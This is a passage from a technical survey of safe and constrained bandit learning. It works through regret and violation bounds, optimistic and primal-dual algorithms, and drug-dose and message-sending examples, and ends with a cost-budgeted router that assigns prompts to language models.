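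Regret also remains, even when the assumption is correct. Zhang and colleagues prove that with linear costs, a known safe action and a known distance Γ between its cost and the limit, a learner that stays safe in every round with probability at least 3/4 must in some cases lose on the order of

Δ × min(T, 1/Γ),

where Δ is how much worse the safe action is than the best safe one. Take Δ = 0.20 and 100,000 rounds, and ignore constants. At Γ = 0.05 the loss is 4, which hardly matters. At Γ = 0.00001 it is 20,000, as much as the app loses by sending A to everyone. So the hopeless case with no slack shades gradually into the easy one.

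Similarity between actions can't guarantee safety unless the learner starts with a known safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) deals with a learner that has no known safe action and knows only that the cost functions belong to a mathematically well-behaved class, which makes them learnable. The aim is to minimize violations, since the learner can't rule them out in its first steps.

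### Loosening the limit

Under Premise 4, the limit applies to every action, and it applies from the first round. A company can relax the second condition by declaring a trial period, in which it sends B to a few hundred users and suspends the limit for them. A pilot study is often a trial period of this kind. The company can easily state the potential harm in advance, and it can inform or compensate the users affected.

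Applying the limit to the policy's expected opt-out rate relaxes the first part. The app then sends an untested message to a random share p of users and A to the rest. In the worst case, everyone who gets the new message opts out, so the expected opt-out rate is at most 0.05(1 − p) + p, which stays within 0.10 if p is at most about 5.3%. Even in world 2, the policy stays within its limit in every round while the app gathers data on B. After about 3,500 users, the app has sent B the roughly 185 times needed to show that it is unsafe. Users who receive B still opt out at twice the rate the company considers acceptable.

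The calculation depends on A having some slack and on opt-out rates never exceeding 1. If A's opt-out rate were exactly 0.10, p would have to be zero, and no positive p would be small enough if the possible harm had no upper bound. According to *Learning When Not to Learn*, papers that obtain zero violation from a safe fallback generally assume both known slack and a bound on how bad a single round can be.

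Regret also depends on how much slack the learner starts with. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) consider limits on a policy's expected cost. They prove that any safe algorithm must in some cases have regret on the order of √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), where d is the margin of the known safe policy and ρ is the largest margin of any policy. In the example, A has the lowest opt-out rate, so d and ρ are both 0.05 and the second term is 400, ignoring constants. If A had an opt-out rate of 0.099 and B still had 0.08, d would be 0.001, ρ would be 0.02 and the second term would be 50,000. The first term doesn't depend on d because a learner can use its first safe policy to find one with a larger margin and then explore from there.

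With a cumulative limit, the learner no longer needs a safe action. Sridharan and Yoo show this for the problem in which the zero action reveals nothing. If the sum of f·a over all rounds only has to grow more slowly than T, the learner may take any action that could still be safe, and each mistake improves its estimate of f. Bernasconi and colleagues obtain sublinear regret and cumulative violation, neither of which depends on the slack of a known strategy. But a cumulative limit allows what the company wanted to prevent in world 2 until the learner recognizes it.

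Stradi and colleagues go further when a strictly safe policy exists but the learner doesn't know which one it is. Their algorithm keeps the total excess below a constant, however long it runs, and its regret is still sublinear. That constant can be large, though. Zuo and Stradi give the bound as 1/ρ⁴, apart from other factors, which is 160,000 for ρ = 0.05. The app could send C to a million users, at an excess of 0.15 each, and still be below that. This is an upper bound and the algorithm may do much better, but the guarantee alone would not reassure the company. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) separates the same two cases. An agent can aim for zero violation if it knows a strictly safe policy, but must accept a bounded amount if it knows only that one exists.

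Another option is to fix the rate of violations in advance. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) does this for tuning a system by trying one setting after another. Guaranteeing zero violations there takes strong assumptions about the constraint function. Its method instead lets the operator choose the rate, which can be low but not zero. This suits an operator who can accept a limited number of violations and knows little about the constraint function. For the app, the operator would decide beforehand how many users may receive a message over the limit.

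### Staying with the baseline

The remaining choice is to give up premise 5 and send A forever. This needs no new assumptions, and nobody receives a message over the limit. In world 1, the app loses 0.20 clicks per user for as long as it runs.

Linear regret is a serious objection mainly when the baseline is poor and the run is long. If the company has only 1,000 messages left to send, it loses at most 200 clicks, and it could not have shown that B was within the limit anyway, since this takes about 4,600 sends. If A had a click rate of 0.49 instead of 0.30, the loss compared with B would be 0.01 clicks per user.

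Some researchers measure regret only against actions that the learner, from its starting point, could eventually show to be safe. When the messages are unrelated, A is the only such action, so an app that always sends A has zero regret by this measure. Users still don't get B, but the measure doesn't count that loss.

A company might also ask for a guarantee about clicks, for example that the app always earns at least 90% of what A would have earned. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) notes that this kind of guarantee alone still allows linear regret against the best policy. An app that earned 0.27 clicks per user forever would meet it, while doing worse than A and losing 0.23 clicks per user compared with B. A much stricter guarantee can also lead to linear regret. The same paper cites a result that if a learner sees only the outcome of the action it takes, and may never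 fall more than a constant amount behind one fixed action, its regret against other actions is linear in the worst case. A learner that may lose almost nothing compared with A cannot try B enough to find out whether B is better. The cited result concerns rewards and involves no cost limit.

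## How many unsafe trials learning requires

Suppose the company accepts that the app will send some messages over the limit while it learns which ones those are, and asks only that it send few of them. For a fixed list of unrelated actions, the smallest possible number of these sends grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds and depends heavily on how far each action is over the limit. For C, which is far over the limit, the number is about 100 among 10,000 users and 150 among a million.

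### Telling an unsafe action from a safe one

Let an action's mean cost be τ + Γ, so that Γ is its excess over the threshold. The learner takes the action n times and compares the average cost with a cut-off halfway between τ and τ + Γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of an unsafe action falls below the cut-off is at most exp(−nΓ²/2). The chance that an action with a cost of exactly τ lands above it has the same bound. Both chances are at most δ once

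n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Γ².

Halving the excess makes the test four times as long, while a smaller δ lengthens it only slowly.

If δ is fixed, the expected loss from permanently dropping the best message by mistake grows in proportion to T. If C were within the limit, it would be the best message, with 0.10 more clicks per user than B. A learner that wrongly dropped it for good with probability 0.05 would lose an average of 5,000 clicks per million users. To prevent the loss from growing this way, δ has to shrink roughly like 1/T. Then ln(1/δ) becomes ln T, and the number of trials is on the order of ln T/Γ².

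For C, with Γ = 0.15 and T = 10,000, the formula gives about 820 sends. This is far too many, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events. A sharper count compares how likely the data are under the two rates. An opt-out is 2.5 times as likely if C's rate is 0.25 as it is if the rate is 0.10, and a user who stays is 0.83 times as likely. The learner can multiply these factors over all recipients. If the true rate is 0.25, the logarithm of the product grows on average by

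d(0.25‖0.10) = 0.25 ln(0.25/0.10) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.90) ≈ 0.092

per send. The general formula is d(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how fast data from an outcome with probability a count against probability b. After 100 sends and 25 opt-outs, the data favour 0.25 over 0.10 by about 10,000 to 1, which is the strength of evidence needed for 10,000 rounds.

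### The lower bound

Chen and colleagues prove that no generally good learner can do with much less. Let N be the number of times the learner takes some suboptimal action, with mean reward μ and mean cost c, in T rounds. As T goes to infinity, the ratio of the expected value of N to ln T is eventually at least

1 / (D_reward + D_cost),

up to an error that vanishes.

- D_reward is d(μ‖μ*) if the action earns less than the best permitted action, and zero otherwise.
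- D_cost is d(c‖τ) if the action is over the limit, and zero otherwise.

Message C earns more clicks than B, so its D_reward is zero and its bound depends only on opt-outs. That bound is ln T/0.092, which is 100 at T = 10,000 and 150 at T = 1,000,000. For a safe message that earns fewer clicks than B, such as A, the bound depends only on clicks. If the app did not already know A's rates, it would have to send A about 170 times in a million rounds, since d(0.30‖0.50) is 0.082.

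The proof again compares two worlds. The only change in the second world is that C's opt-out rate is exactly 0.10, which makes C the best permitted message. A good learner sends C to almost nobody in the first world and to almost everybody in the second. It can distinguish the worlds only by sending C, because everything else is the same in both. Each send adds 0.092 on average to the evidence that separates the worlds, and a learner that is rarely wrong in either one needs a total of about ln T of this evidence.

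The result assumes that outcomes are yes or no and that an action's reward and cost are independent. It also requires the learner to do well on every such problem, meaning that the expected number of times it takes any suboptimal action grows more slowly than any power of T. An app that always sends A makes no unsafe trials, but it doesn't meet this requirement because it fails whenever B is safe. The bound is also asymptotic. The figures for C are leading terms, so a learner that sent C only 60 times in 10,000 rounds would not contradict the theorem.

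Two years earlier, Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020) gave a more general bound in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*. They study an investor who wants a low average loss and limits the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Their bound replaces the sum of two distances with a single distance, the smallest change to an action's outcomes that would make it the best permitted action. The bound doesn't require yes-or-no outcomes or independence. They call actions like C, which are attractive but over the limit, "deceiver arms".

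### Actions just over the limit

The number of trials depends heavily on C's opt-out rate. The table gives the leading term for a million users and the expected opt-outs beyond those a message exactly at the limit would cause.

| C's opt-out rate | Distance from 0.10 | Sends of C | Excess opt-outs per send | Excess opt-outs in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.092 | 150 | 0.15 | 22 |
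| 0.15 | 0.012 | 1,100 | 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.12 | 0.0021 | 6,600 | 0.02 | 130 |
| 0.105 | 0.00014 | 101,000 | 0.005 | 500 |

The learner tries messages just over the limit most often, and each of those trials does the least harm. Total harm still rises as the excess shrinks, because halving the excess takes about four times as many sends and so roughly doubles the total. This stops when the learner runs out of users. The leading term reaches a million, the number of users, at a rate of about 0.1016. Even if everyone received C at that rate, there would be only about 1,600 opt-outs beyond the 100,000 that the limit allows. Closer to the limit, the total falls.

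The worst total for a single message grows roughly like √T, not like ln T. Similarly, Chen and colleagues prove that their combined measure of lost reward and excess cost grows at most like √(KT ln T) for K actions, however small the gaps. They prefer this measure to a count of unsafe trials because the count can become huge when an excess is too small to detect in practice.

### The doubly optimistic algorithm

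The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose comes close to the lower bound and needs no known safe action. It is optimistic about both cost and reward:

1. Take each action once.
2. In every later round, compute a lower confidence bound on the cost of each action.
3. Keep the actions whose lower bound is at most τ. These are the ones that might be safe.
4. Among them, take the action with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward.
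5. Observe the reward and the cost, and update the bounds.

(A pessimistic method would instead keep only the actions whose upper bound on cost is at most τ.)

The confidence bounds use the same distance as the lower bound on trials. After n sends of C, the lower bound on its opt-out rate is the smallest q for which n × d(observed rate‖q) is at most ln t + 3 ln ln t, where t is the current round. If the observed rate is 0.25, the system stops sending C once 0.092n exceeds that sum, which takes a little over 100 sends early in the run. As t grows, the lower bound on the rate slowly falls and the system occasionally sends C again, bringing the total to about 170 by round 10,000 and 235 by round one million. Most of the unsafe sends therefore happen at the start. These totals are above 100 and 150 because of the 3 ln ln t term, which shrinks relative to ln t as t grows but is still more than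 half as large after a million rounds.

An unsafe action cannot stay in the set for long, because its lower bound on cost rises above τ as data accumulate. The learner would lose reward if the best permitted action were missing from the set, but this rarely happens, because that action's true cost is at most τ and its lower bound is almost always below its true cost. By the researchers' bound, it is missing in at most about 18 of a million rounds on average. While it is in the set, the usual argument for optimism applies, and the learner takes a safe but worse action only until that action's upper bound on reward falls below μ*.

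For an action like C, the leading term of this algorithm's guarantee equals the lower bound. The algorithm stops trying an action that is both unsafe and worse once the evidence on either clicks or opt-outs is enough to rule it out. For such an action, the guarantee divides by the larger of the two distances, while the lower bound divides by their sum, so the guarantee can be up to twice the lower bound. An algorithm that combined the two kinds of evidence might close this gap.

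Chen and colleagues assume that at least one action, such as a placebo, is always within the limit. The algorithm of Kagrecha and colleagues works on the same principle but also handles the case where no action is safe. Whenever its set of possibly safe actions is empty, it takes the action that may have the lowest risk, and at the end it reports whether the limit appears to have been achievable. Kagrecha and colleagues prove that a learner which rarely takes bad actions cannot make the probability of a wrong report fall exponentially with T, because it spends too few trials on the actions it has dropped.

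Thompson sampling, a common randomized alternative to confidence bounds, draws a plausible value for each action from the learner's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Chen and colleagues show that this works for rewards but can fail for costs. If the best action's cost is exactly at the limit, the drawn cost is above the limit about half the time, so the learner keeps rejecting it. In their simulation of this case, regret grew linearly. Replacing the random cost draw with a low percentile of the same beliefs solved the problem.

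### The 2022 simulations

In the four-arm simulation described earlier, Chen and colleagues compared the doubly optimistic algorithm with two policy-based methods over 100 trials of 50,000 rounds each. The arms had mean rewards of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 and mean risks of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The risk limit was 0.5, so the third arm was the best choice and the fourth, which had the same mean reward, was unsafe. The doubly optimistic algorithm played the fourth arm about 550 times, close to the leading term ln(50,000)/d(0.6‖0.5), which is 537. The policy-based methods played it at least 8,000 times. Each play was 0.1 over the limit, so the total excess was about 55 for the doubly optimistic algorithm and at least 800 for the policy-based methods.

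In another test, the third arm had a reward of 0.5, so switching evenly between the second and fourth arms gave the same average reward and risk as playing the third arm alone. The policy-based methods could settle on either, and their number of unsafe plays grew linearly. These methods were designed to limit average risk, which permits such plays, so the test mainly shows that an operator who wants a limit on each action shouldn't use an algorithm designed for averages.

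The researchers also used the results of the rheumatoid arthritis trial to simulate 50,000 patients 500 times, with a 21% limit on infections.

| Dose | Patients helped | Infections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 mg | 36.0% | 16.0% |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% |

The best permitted dose is 75 mg, while 25 mg and 300 mg are over the limit. The 300 mg dose is a deceiver, and its leading term in the theoretical bound on unsafe doses is about 570 patients. Ruling out 25 mg by infections alone would take about 1,600 patients, but it also helps far fewer people than 75 mg does, and that difference becomes clear after about 320. In the simulations, the number of unsafe doses stayed well within the bound, whose leading term is about 880 in total. The version with Bayesian estimates of both reward and cost did best, although the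 simulated data suited its assumptions.

The trial data also show how slow learning is near the limit. If the limit were 20%, the 150 mg dose would exceed it by 0.9 percentage points, and the researchers expected to need runs of 100,000 patients just to get the dose's share below about a third. No dose-finding trial is nearly that large, so in a real trial a logarithmic bound is informative about doses that are clearly too high but of little use for doses near the limit.

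The guarantees also apply to averages over many runs, and a single run can go much worse. In a separate simulation with three arms, where each wrong choice added 0.1 to the combined measure, one run of the Bayesian version reached about 2,100, or about 21,000 wrong choices in 50,000 rounds.

### When the best action lies exactly on the limit

If the learner chooses from a short list of doses, it only has to find out which side of the limit each one is on. If it can choose any dose, the best one is often exactly at the limit, and locating it is harder. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives a simple example. The benefit equals the dose x, the side effects are ax for an unknown a near 0.5, and the limit on them is 0.25, so the best dose is 0.25/a. After t patients, the learner can know a only to within about 1/√t. It loses benefit if it chooses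 too low a dose and breaks the limit if it chooses too high a dose. Over T patients, these errors add up to about √T, so no algorithm can keep both regret and total violation logarithmic on all such problems.

The app has the same difficulty when the limit is on the policy's expected cost. The best policy sends C to 11.8% of users, a share that depends on the exact opt-out rates of B and C.

Chen and colleagues also describe two conditions under which total violation still grows slowly. When the actions form a finite list, the doubly optimistic method has regret and total violation of order ln² T, even if the actions' costs are linearly related. With a continuous range of actions, total violation also grows like ln² T if it includes only the excess beyond a small tolerance. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds with a tolerance of 0.05, this violation had almost stopped growing by round 5,000.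 Both conditions are reasonable for drugs, since tablets come in fixed sizes and doctors rarely set a limit on side effects so precisely that a tiny excess matters.

Finding the next action with their method is NP-hard, so the computing time may grow very quickly as problems get larger. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) avoids this by adding random noise to the estimates and solving an ordinary linear programme. Regret and violation still grow like √T, but the bounds are larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of dimensions.

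An operator can sometimes choose whether the √T appears as lost reward or as violation. Ben Yahmed and colleagues study a platform that must earn each of its content providers a minimum average revenue. Their optimistic algorithm has polylogarithmic regret, growing like a power of ln T, and violation of order √T. Their pessimistic algorithm has regret of order √T and polylogarithmic violation. The 2025 version of their paper, *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, proves that the sum of regret and violation must reach order √T in the worst case.

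### When costs change over time

The logarithmic results assume that each action's mean cost stays the same. In *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, Aggarwal (2026) compares two problems to show what can happen when it changes. In the first, the constraint is fixed, but each reading is off by a set amount, randomly too high or too low. In the second, the readings are exact, but the constraint moves randomly up or down by that amount each round. The learner sees the same numbers in both. A cautious learner would lose reward in the first problem, and a less cautious one would break the limit in about half of all rounds in the second. For noise with standard deviation σ, either the expected regret in the first or the expected total excess in the second is at least T × min(σ, 1)/6. Knowing that the noise is Gaussian and how large it is hardly helps the learner. The total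 excess can still grow slowly if later rounds below the limit may offset it.

The app would have this problem if its users' patience changed from day to day. If 15 of 100 recipients opted out, that count wouldn't show whether the message was over the limit that day or was within it and drew more opt-outs than expected by chance.

Slower or more regular changes may be manageable. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) bounds the expected number of violations when the contexts drift between episodes. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) extends the optimistic approach to problems in which actions change later states. In this setting, an action also counts as unsafe if it can lead to a state with no safe way to continue. Without being given a safe policy, the learner keeps its total excess over the cost threshold across K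 episodes to order √K in the worst case. The total is polylogarithmic in K if every action over the threshold exceeds it by at least some fixed amount.

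## Penalties and budgets that respond to observed costs

The doubly optimistic algorithm drops a message once the data show that it is over the limit. Another family, called primal-dual methods, keeps every message available but subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each unit of cost. The learner takes the action with the highest reward after the penalty and adjusts λ as it observes costs. The methods are called primal-dual because they look for the best action (the primal problem) and the right penalty (the dual problem) at the same time. They are quick to compute and suit cumulative limits, but the learner can exceed the limit while λ is still too low.

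### A price on opt-outs

The price comes from the Lagrangian, a standard tool for maximizing something under a limit. Instead of maximizing the reward μ(π) subject to c(π) ≤ τ, the learner maximizes

μ(π) − λ(c(π) − τ).

At the right price, the best policy within the limit also maximizes this expression. The term λτ is the same for every action, so the learner only has to compare μ(a) − λc(a). After each round it updates the price:

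λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η(yₜ − τ)).

Here yₜ is the observed cost and η is the step size. With τ = 0.10, each opt-out adds 0.90η to the penalty and each user who stays subtracts 0.10η.

Suppose the app already knows every click and opt-out rate but starts with λ = 0. C scores 0.60 − 0.25λ and B scores 0.50 − 0.08λ, so the app sends C until λ passes 0.10/0.17, or about 0.588. Each send of C raises λ by 0.15η on average. At η = 0.01 this is 0.0015, and the app sends C to about 390 users before it first switches to B. At η = 0.1 it switches after about 39 users.

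B's opt-out rate is just under the limit, so each send of B lowers the price by only 0.02η on average. After seven or eight sends of B, the price is back below 0.588 and the app sends C again. The app keeps alternating like this, and C goes to about 11.8% of users, the same share as in the best policy under a limit on expected cost. The average opt-out rate settles at 0.10.

At a penalty of 0.588, B and C are equally attractive, and a limit on the average permits a mixture of the two. The average meets the limit even though the app sends C to nearly 118,000 of every million users. If sends of B are not allowed to offset sends of C, the total excess grows by about 17,600 opt-outs per million users. Better data would not help, since the app had all the rates from the start.

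The step size determines the size of the first overshoot. The penalty rises by at least η(yₜ − τ) in each round, so the total excess over T rounds is at most the final penalty divided by η. In the example, that is about 59 opt-outs at η = 0.01 and 6 at η = 0.1. But a large step makes the penalty erratic. At η = 10, a single opt-out raises it by 9, past the 6.67 at which A overtakes B. The app then sends A to people who could have had B.

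The reward the learner loses in a round is at most λₜ(τ − c(aₜ)), because its choice always scores at least as high as the best permitted policy. It can lose reward only when the cost of its action is below the limit. Combining this bound with the update rule gives an expected regret of at most ηT/2 when costs lie between 0 and 1. With η = 1/√T, regret and total excess are both of order √T, as long as the price stays bounded. For a million users, η is 0.001, the regret is at most 500 clicks and the excess is about 590 opt-outs.

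Choosing a good fixed penalty requires knowing the rates. In the app, any fixed penalty between 0.588 and 6.67 would send B to everyone, which is a good result, but a lower one sends C to everyone and a higher one sends A. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011) prove in *Trading Regret for Efficiency* that for any fixed penalty, there is a sequence of problems on which either the regret or the violation of a standard learning algorithm grows linearly.

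### Why a cumulative limit is easier to meet

If the constraint is unknown but doesn't change, a learner can also satisfy a cumulative limit without using a penalty. In a method that Sridharan and Yoo analyse, the learner keeps all the cost functions that fit the data so far. An action stays available if its cost is within the limit under at least one of these functions. An ordinary learning algorithm, which need not account for safety, then chooses among the available actions.

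Let w be the largest difference between the remaining functions' estimates of the chosen action's cost. At least one of these estimates is within the limit, and with high probability the true function is among those remaining, so the true cost can exceed the limit by at most w. If w is large, the observed cost helps eliminate wrong functions, so large excesses can't continue for long.

Their Lemma 4.4 makes this precise. It uses the eluder dimension E(α), which measures how long a sequence of actions can be if the cost of each one is still uncertain by more than α given the earlier ones. With R as a bound on the total squared error of the cost predictions, the total violation is at most

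αT + 20 × R × E(α)/α,

for whichever α makes this smallest. The first term covers rounds in which the functions nearly agree, and the second covers the others. For linear costs in d dimensions, R and E(α) are both about d, ignoring logarithms. Setting α = d/√T then gives a violation of order d√T. The regret is simply that of the ordinary algorithm.

A learner that must be safe in every round has to replace each proposed action with one that is certainly safe, and it can get stuck at this step. A cumulative limit removes the need for this replacement.

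The lemma bounds the total violation when safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. Its proof bounds each round's excess separately by a nonnegative w, so the same bound holds if we count only the excess from unsafe rounds. In the app, this method would eventually stop sending C, whereas the price method with a cumulative limit would keep sending it.

### Rates for long-term constraints

Much of the theory of cumulative limits comes from online convex optimization, where the learner picks a point in each round and then sees the whole loss function, including how other points would have done. Research on "long-term constraints" began as a way to save computing time. A standard algorithm moves a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss and then projects the result back onto the permitted set, which can be slow if the set has a complicated shape. Mahdavi and colleagues let the point leave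 the set in some rounds, provided the constraints hold over the whole run. The learner already knows the constraints, so it breaks them to save computation rather than to learn what they are.

The first algorithm has regret of order √T and constraint violation of order T^(3/4) over T rounds. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000. A modified version has no violation in the long run, but its regret rises to order T^(3/4). If the constraints are linear, a third algorithm achieves order T^(2/3) for both regret and violation, and T^(2/3) is 10,000 for a million rounds.

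Later work closed most of the gap. According to Sridharan and Yoo, Yu and Neely reduced the violation to a constant in 2020 for fixed, known constraints, while keeping regret at √T. Constraints that an adversary may change from round to round are harder to handle. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) credits Guo and co-authors with √T regret and T^(3/4) violation in 2022, and Sinha and Vaze with about √T for both in 2024. Sinha and Vaze use a penalty that grows exponentially with the accumulated violation. Aggarwal notes that their bound also holds when only the excess counts.

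In 2026, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze's *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* reported violation below √T, which had seemed to be a barrier in this harder problem, while keeping √T regret. A few months later, *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constrained Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026) examined how little violation one standard algorithm can achieve. Such a bound applies only to that algorithm, so another algorithm may still do better.

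Rates have been slower for bandits, because the learner sees only the outcome of the action it takes. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* summarizes the results for contexts drawn from a fixed distribution. If some policy is below the limit by a known margin γ, regret and violation are both of order √T/γ. The first method that didn't need such a margin had regret and violation of order T^(3/4), and a later one reduced both to √T.

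### When an adversary changes the constraint

All these results for changing constraints compare the learner with a policy that meets the constraint in every round. It would seem more natural to compare it with the best fixed policy that meets the limit on average over the whole run. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, prove that no learner can always match that policy. Their counterexample has two actions and two kinds of day:

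| Action | Good day: reward, cost | Bad day: reward, cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Cautious | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

The learner must keep its average cost at or below zero, and it chooses each day before it knows whether the day is bad. If at most half of the days are bad, it can be bold every day, stay within the limit and earn 1 per day. If all days are bad, it can be bold at most half the time and earns at most 0 per day on average.

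Suppose the run begins with bad days. If they continue and the learner keeps choosing the bold action, it will break the limit, so it has to become cautious at some point. Once it has been cautious on a quarter of the days, say 250 out of 1,000, the adversary switches to good days for another 1,000. Half of all days have now been bad, so always choosing the bold action would have earned 2,000 without breaking the limit. The learner has earned at most 1,500. The adversary can then start again with bad days, and the learner never catches up. Its caution was reasonable at the time and became a mistake only because good days followed.

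Mannor and colleagues also find the best target that a learner can always reach when there is only one constraint. In this example, the target is a reward of 1 − q, where q is the share of bad days. If half the days are bad, the learner is guaranteed 0.5 per day, compared with the 1 per day that was possible in hindsight.

Another option is to choose a weaker benchmark. In *Cautious regret minimization*, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) compare the learner only with policies that also meet the budget over shorter windows. This excludes the policy of always being bold, which exceeds the budget during the 1,000 bad days.

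In a contextual bandit, the adversary might choose the contexts while each action's mean cost in a given context stays fixed. For the app, this means the mix of users may change in any way, but users of the same kind keep the same rates. In *Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, Sarkar and Sinha (2026) predict each action's reward and cost, subtract the predicted cost times a penalty weight from the predicted reward, and give the result to a standard bandit algorithm as if it were the reward. They consider two rules for the weight, which rises either in proportion to the violation so far or exponentially with it.

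Performance again depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark policy only has to meet the limit in expectation for each context, regret and violation are both of order T^(3/4), ignoring the number of actions and the prediction error. If its cost must never exceed the limit, both fall to about √T. The √T rate doesn't apply to the app, because even message A sometimes causes an opt-out.

A fixed total budget B is even harder to meet. Sarkar and Sinha prove that a learner with sublinear regret must in some cases spend on the order of log(T/B) times the budget. For T = 1,000,000 and B = 1,000, that is about seven times the budget, ignoring constants. Suppose the budget covers 1,000 costly actions, and customers arrive in groups of 1,000, each group worth twice as much as the one before. In hindsight, the best policy spends the whole budget on the last group. A learner that doesn't know which group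 is last has to spend about half the budget on every group to earn about as much as that policy.

### Safety margins that shrink

When costs come from a fixed distribution, a learner can make up for its initial overshoot by aiming below the limit. If the app updates its price with a threshold of 0.09, it first sends C to about 370 users, causing 55 more opt-outs than the real limit allows. It then averages 0.01 below the limit and makes up the excess in about 5,500 sends. The cumulative limit holds from then on, but the app sends C to about 5.9% of users and loses about 0.006 clicks per user for as long as it runs.

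A margin that shrinks over time avoids most of this lasting loss. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2021) uses a margin of √(6/t) in round t when there is one constraint. Regret grows like √T, and after a fixed number of rounds the expected total cost stays within the limit from then on. But the largest margin any policy can achieve in the app is 0.05, and with this value the paper's formula guarantees zero violation only after about 250 million rounds. The method also requires the learner to see the cost of every action before choosing, which is impossible for opt-outs.

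These margins work because the total saved later offsets the total overspent earlier. If cancellation isn't allowed, the margin has to cover the error in each round separately. FlexDOME, an algorithm that Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, developed for constrained Markov decision processes, does this in two ways:

- It tightens the threshold by a margin that shrinks like t^(−1/6), where t is the episode. The margin falls to half its initial size after 64 episodes and to a tenth after a million, apart from a logarithmic factor.
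- It damps the oscillation. One extra term rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, so that it doesn't jump between extremes, and another pulls the price slightly towards zero in each update.

The second part, the damping, is needed because the swings of an ordinary adjustable-penalty method can exceed the margin. With damping, the excess in an episode is at most the learning error plus the bias from the extra terms, minus the margin. Both the error and the bias also shrink, at least as fast as t^(−1/6) up to logarithmic factors, and the researchers make the margin large enough to cover them after some number of episodes. The total excess then stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors.

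This raises regret to order T^(5/6), because every margin gives up some reward and the margins shrink slowly. For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Other methods reach √T for both regret and excess-only violation, but their guarantees cover only the average over all the policies used, while FlexDOME's also covers the last policy. With suitable settings, this last policy is within ε of the best reward and has no violation after about 1/ε⁴ episodes.

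FlexDOME assumes that some policy stays strictly within the limit. The learner doesn't have to know this policy, but it needs to know the Slater margin, which is how far within the limit the policy stays, because this margin determines the maximum penalty weight the algorithm can put on violations. Finding the margin in practice may be almost as hard as finding a safe policy.

The "near-constant" bound on violations is also large, because the proof allows the maximum violation in every episode until the margin is small enough for the tightened problem to have a solution. With five-step episodes, this early phase lasts on the order of 20 million episodes, even if every other constant is 1.

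In simulations with 20 states, five actions and five steps, FlexDOME's violation stayed near zero, while two other penalty-based methods oscillated and kept accumulating violations. FlexDOME also oscillated when the researchers removed its damping. With a fixed threshold, it had slightly more regret than the better of the other two methods. However, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 in these runs because it was too cautious. The simulations therefore show that a version of the method can work well, but they don't test the margin in the theorem.

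Such a method limits only a policy's expected cost, so even with an ideal margin it would lead the app to the mixture in which 11.8% of users receive C.

### Routing prompts between language models

A price method suits money better than it suits opt-outs, because the savings from a cheap answer can offset the cost of an expensive one. ParetoBandit, Taberner-Miller's router, is designed to keep the average cost per request below a target B. It scores each model by its estimated quality, plus a bonus for uncertainty, minus a price times the model's cost on a logarithmic scale.

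The price update differs from the basic formula in using a smoothed cost, in which each new request has a weight of 5%:

smoothed cost = 0.95 × old smoothed cost + 0.05 × new cost,

λ ← λ + 0.05 × (smoothed cost/B − 1), kept between 0 and 5.

In the experiments, one answer from the most expensive model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, cost about $0.015, which is 23 times a target of $0.00066. Without smoothing, one such answer would immediately raise λ by about 1.1. Smoothing spreads the increase over later requests, with half of it in the first 14 or so. Whenever λ is above zero, the router also applies a hard ceiling, excluding every model whose price exceeds the highest price in the pool divided by 1 + λ. The most expensive model is always above this ceiling, so the router can use it only when λ is zero.

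The router also gives old observations less weight to respond to changes. This makes the budget harder to keep, because as data on a rarely used model fade, its uncertainty bonus grows and the router becomes more likely to try it, even if it is expensive. Taberner-Miller tested how much the price feedback matters by cutting Gemini's price to almost nothing after 608 prompts and restoring it after another 608. The table gives average spending, as a multiple of the target, for two routers that forget old data at the same rate, only one of which adjusts its price on cost.

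| Target per request | Price feedback | Before the cut | During the cut | After the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.00030 | yes | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| $0.00030 | no | 2.62 | 0.88 | 5.50 |
| $0.00066 | yes | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| $0.00066 | no | 1.50 | 0.43 | 4.13 |
| $0.0019 | yes | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| $0.0019 | no | 3.08 | 0.17 | 4.93 |

During the price cut, ParetoBandit used Gemini more, and at the tightest budget its average quality score rose by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1.

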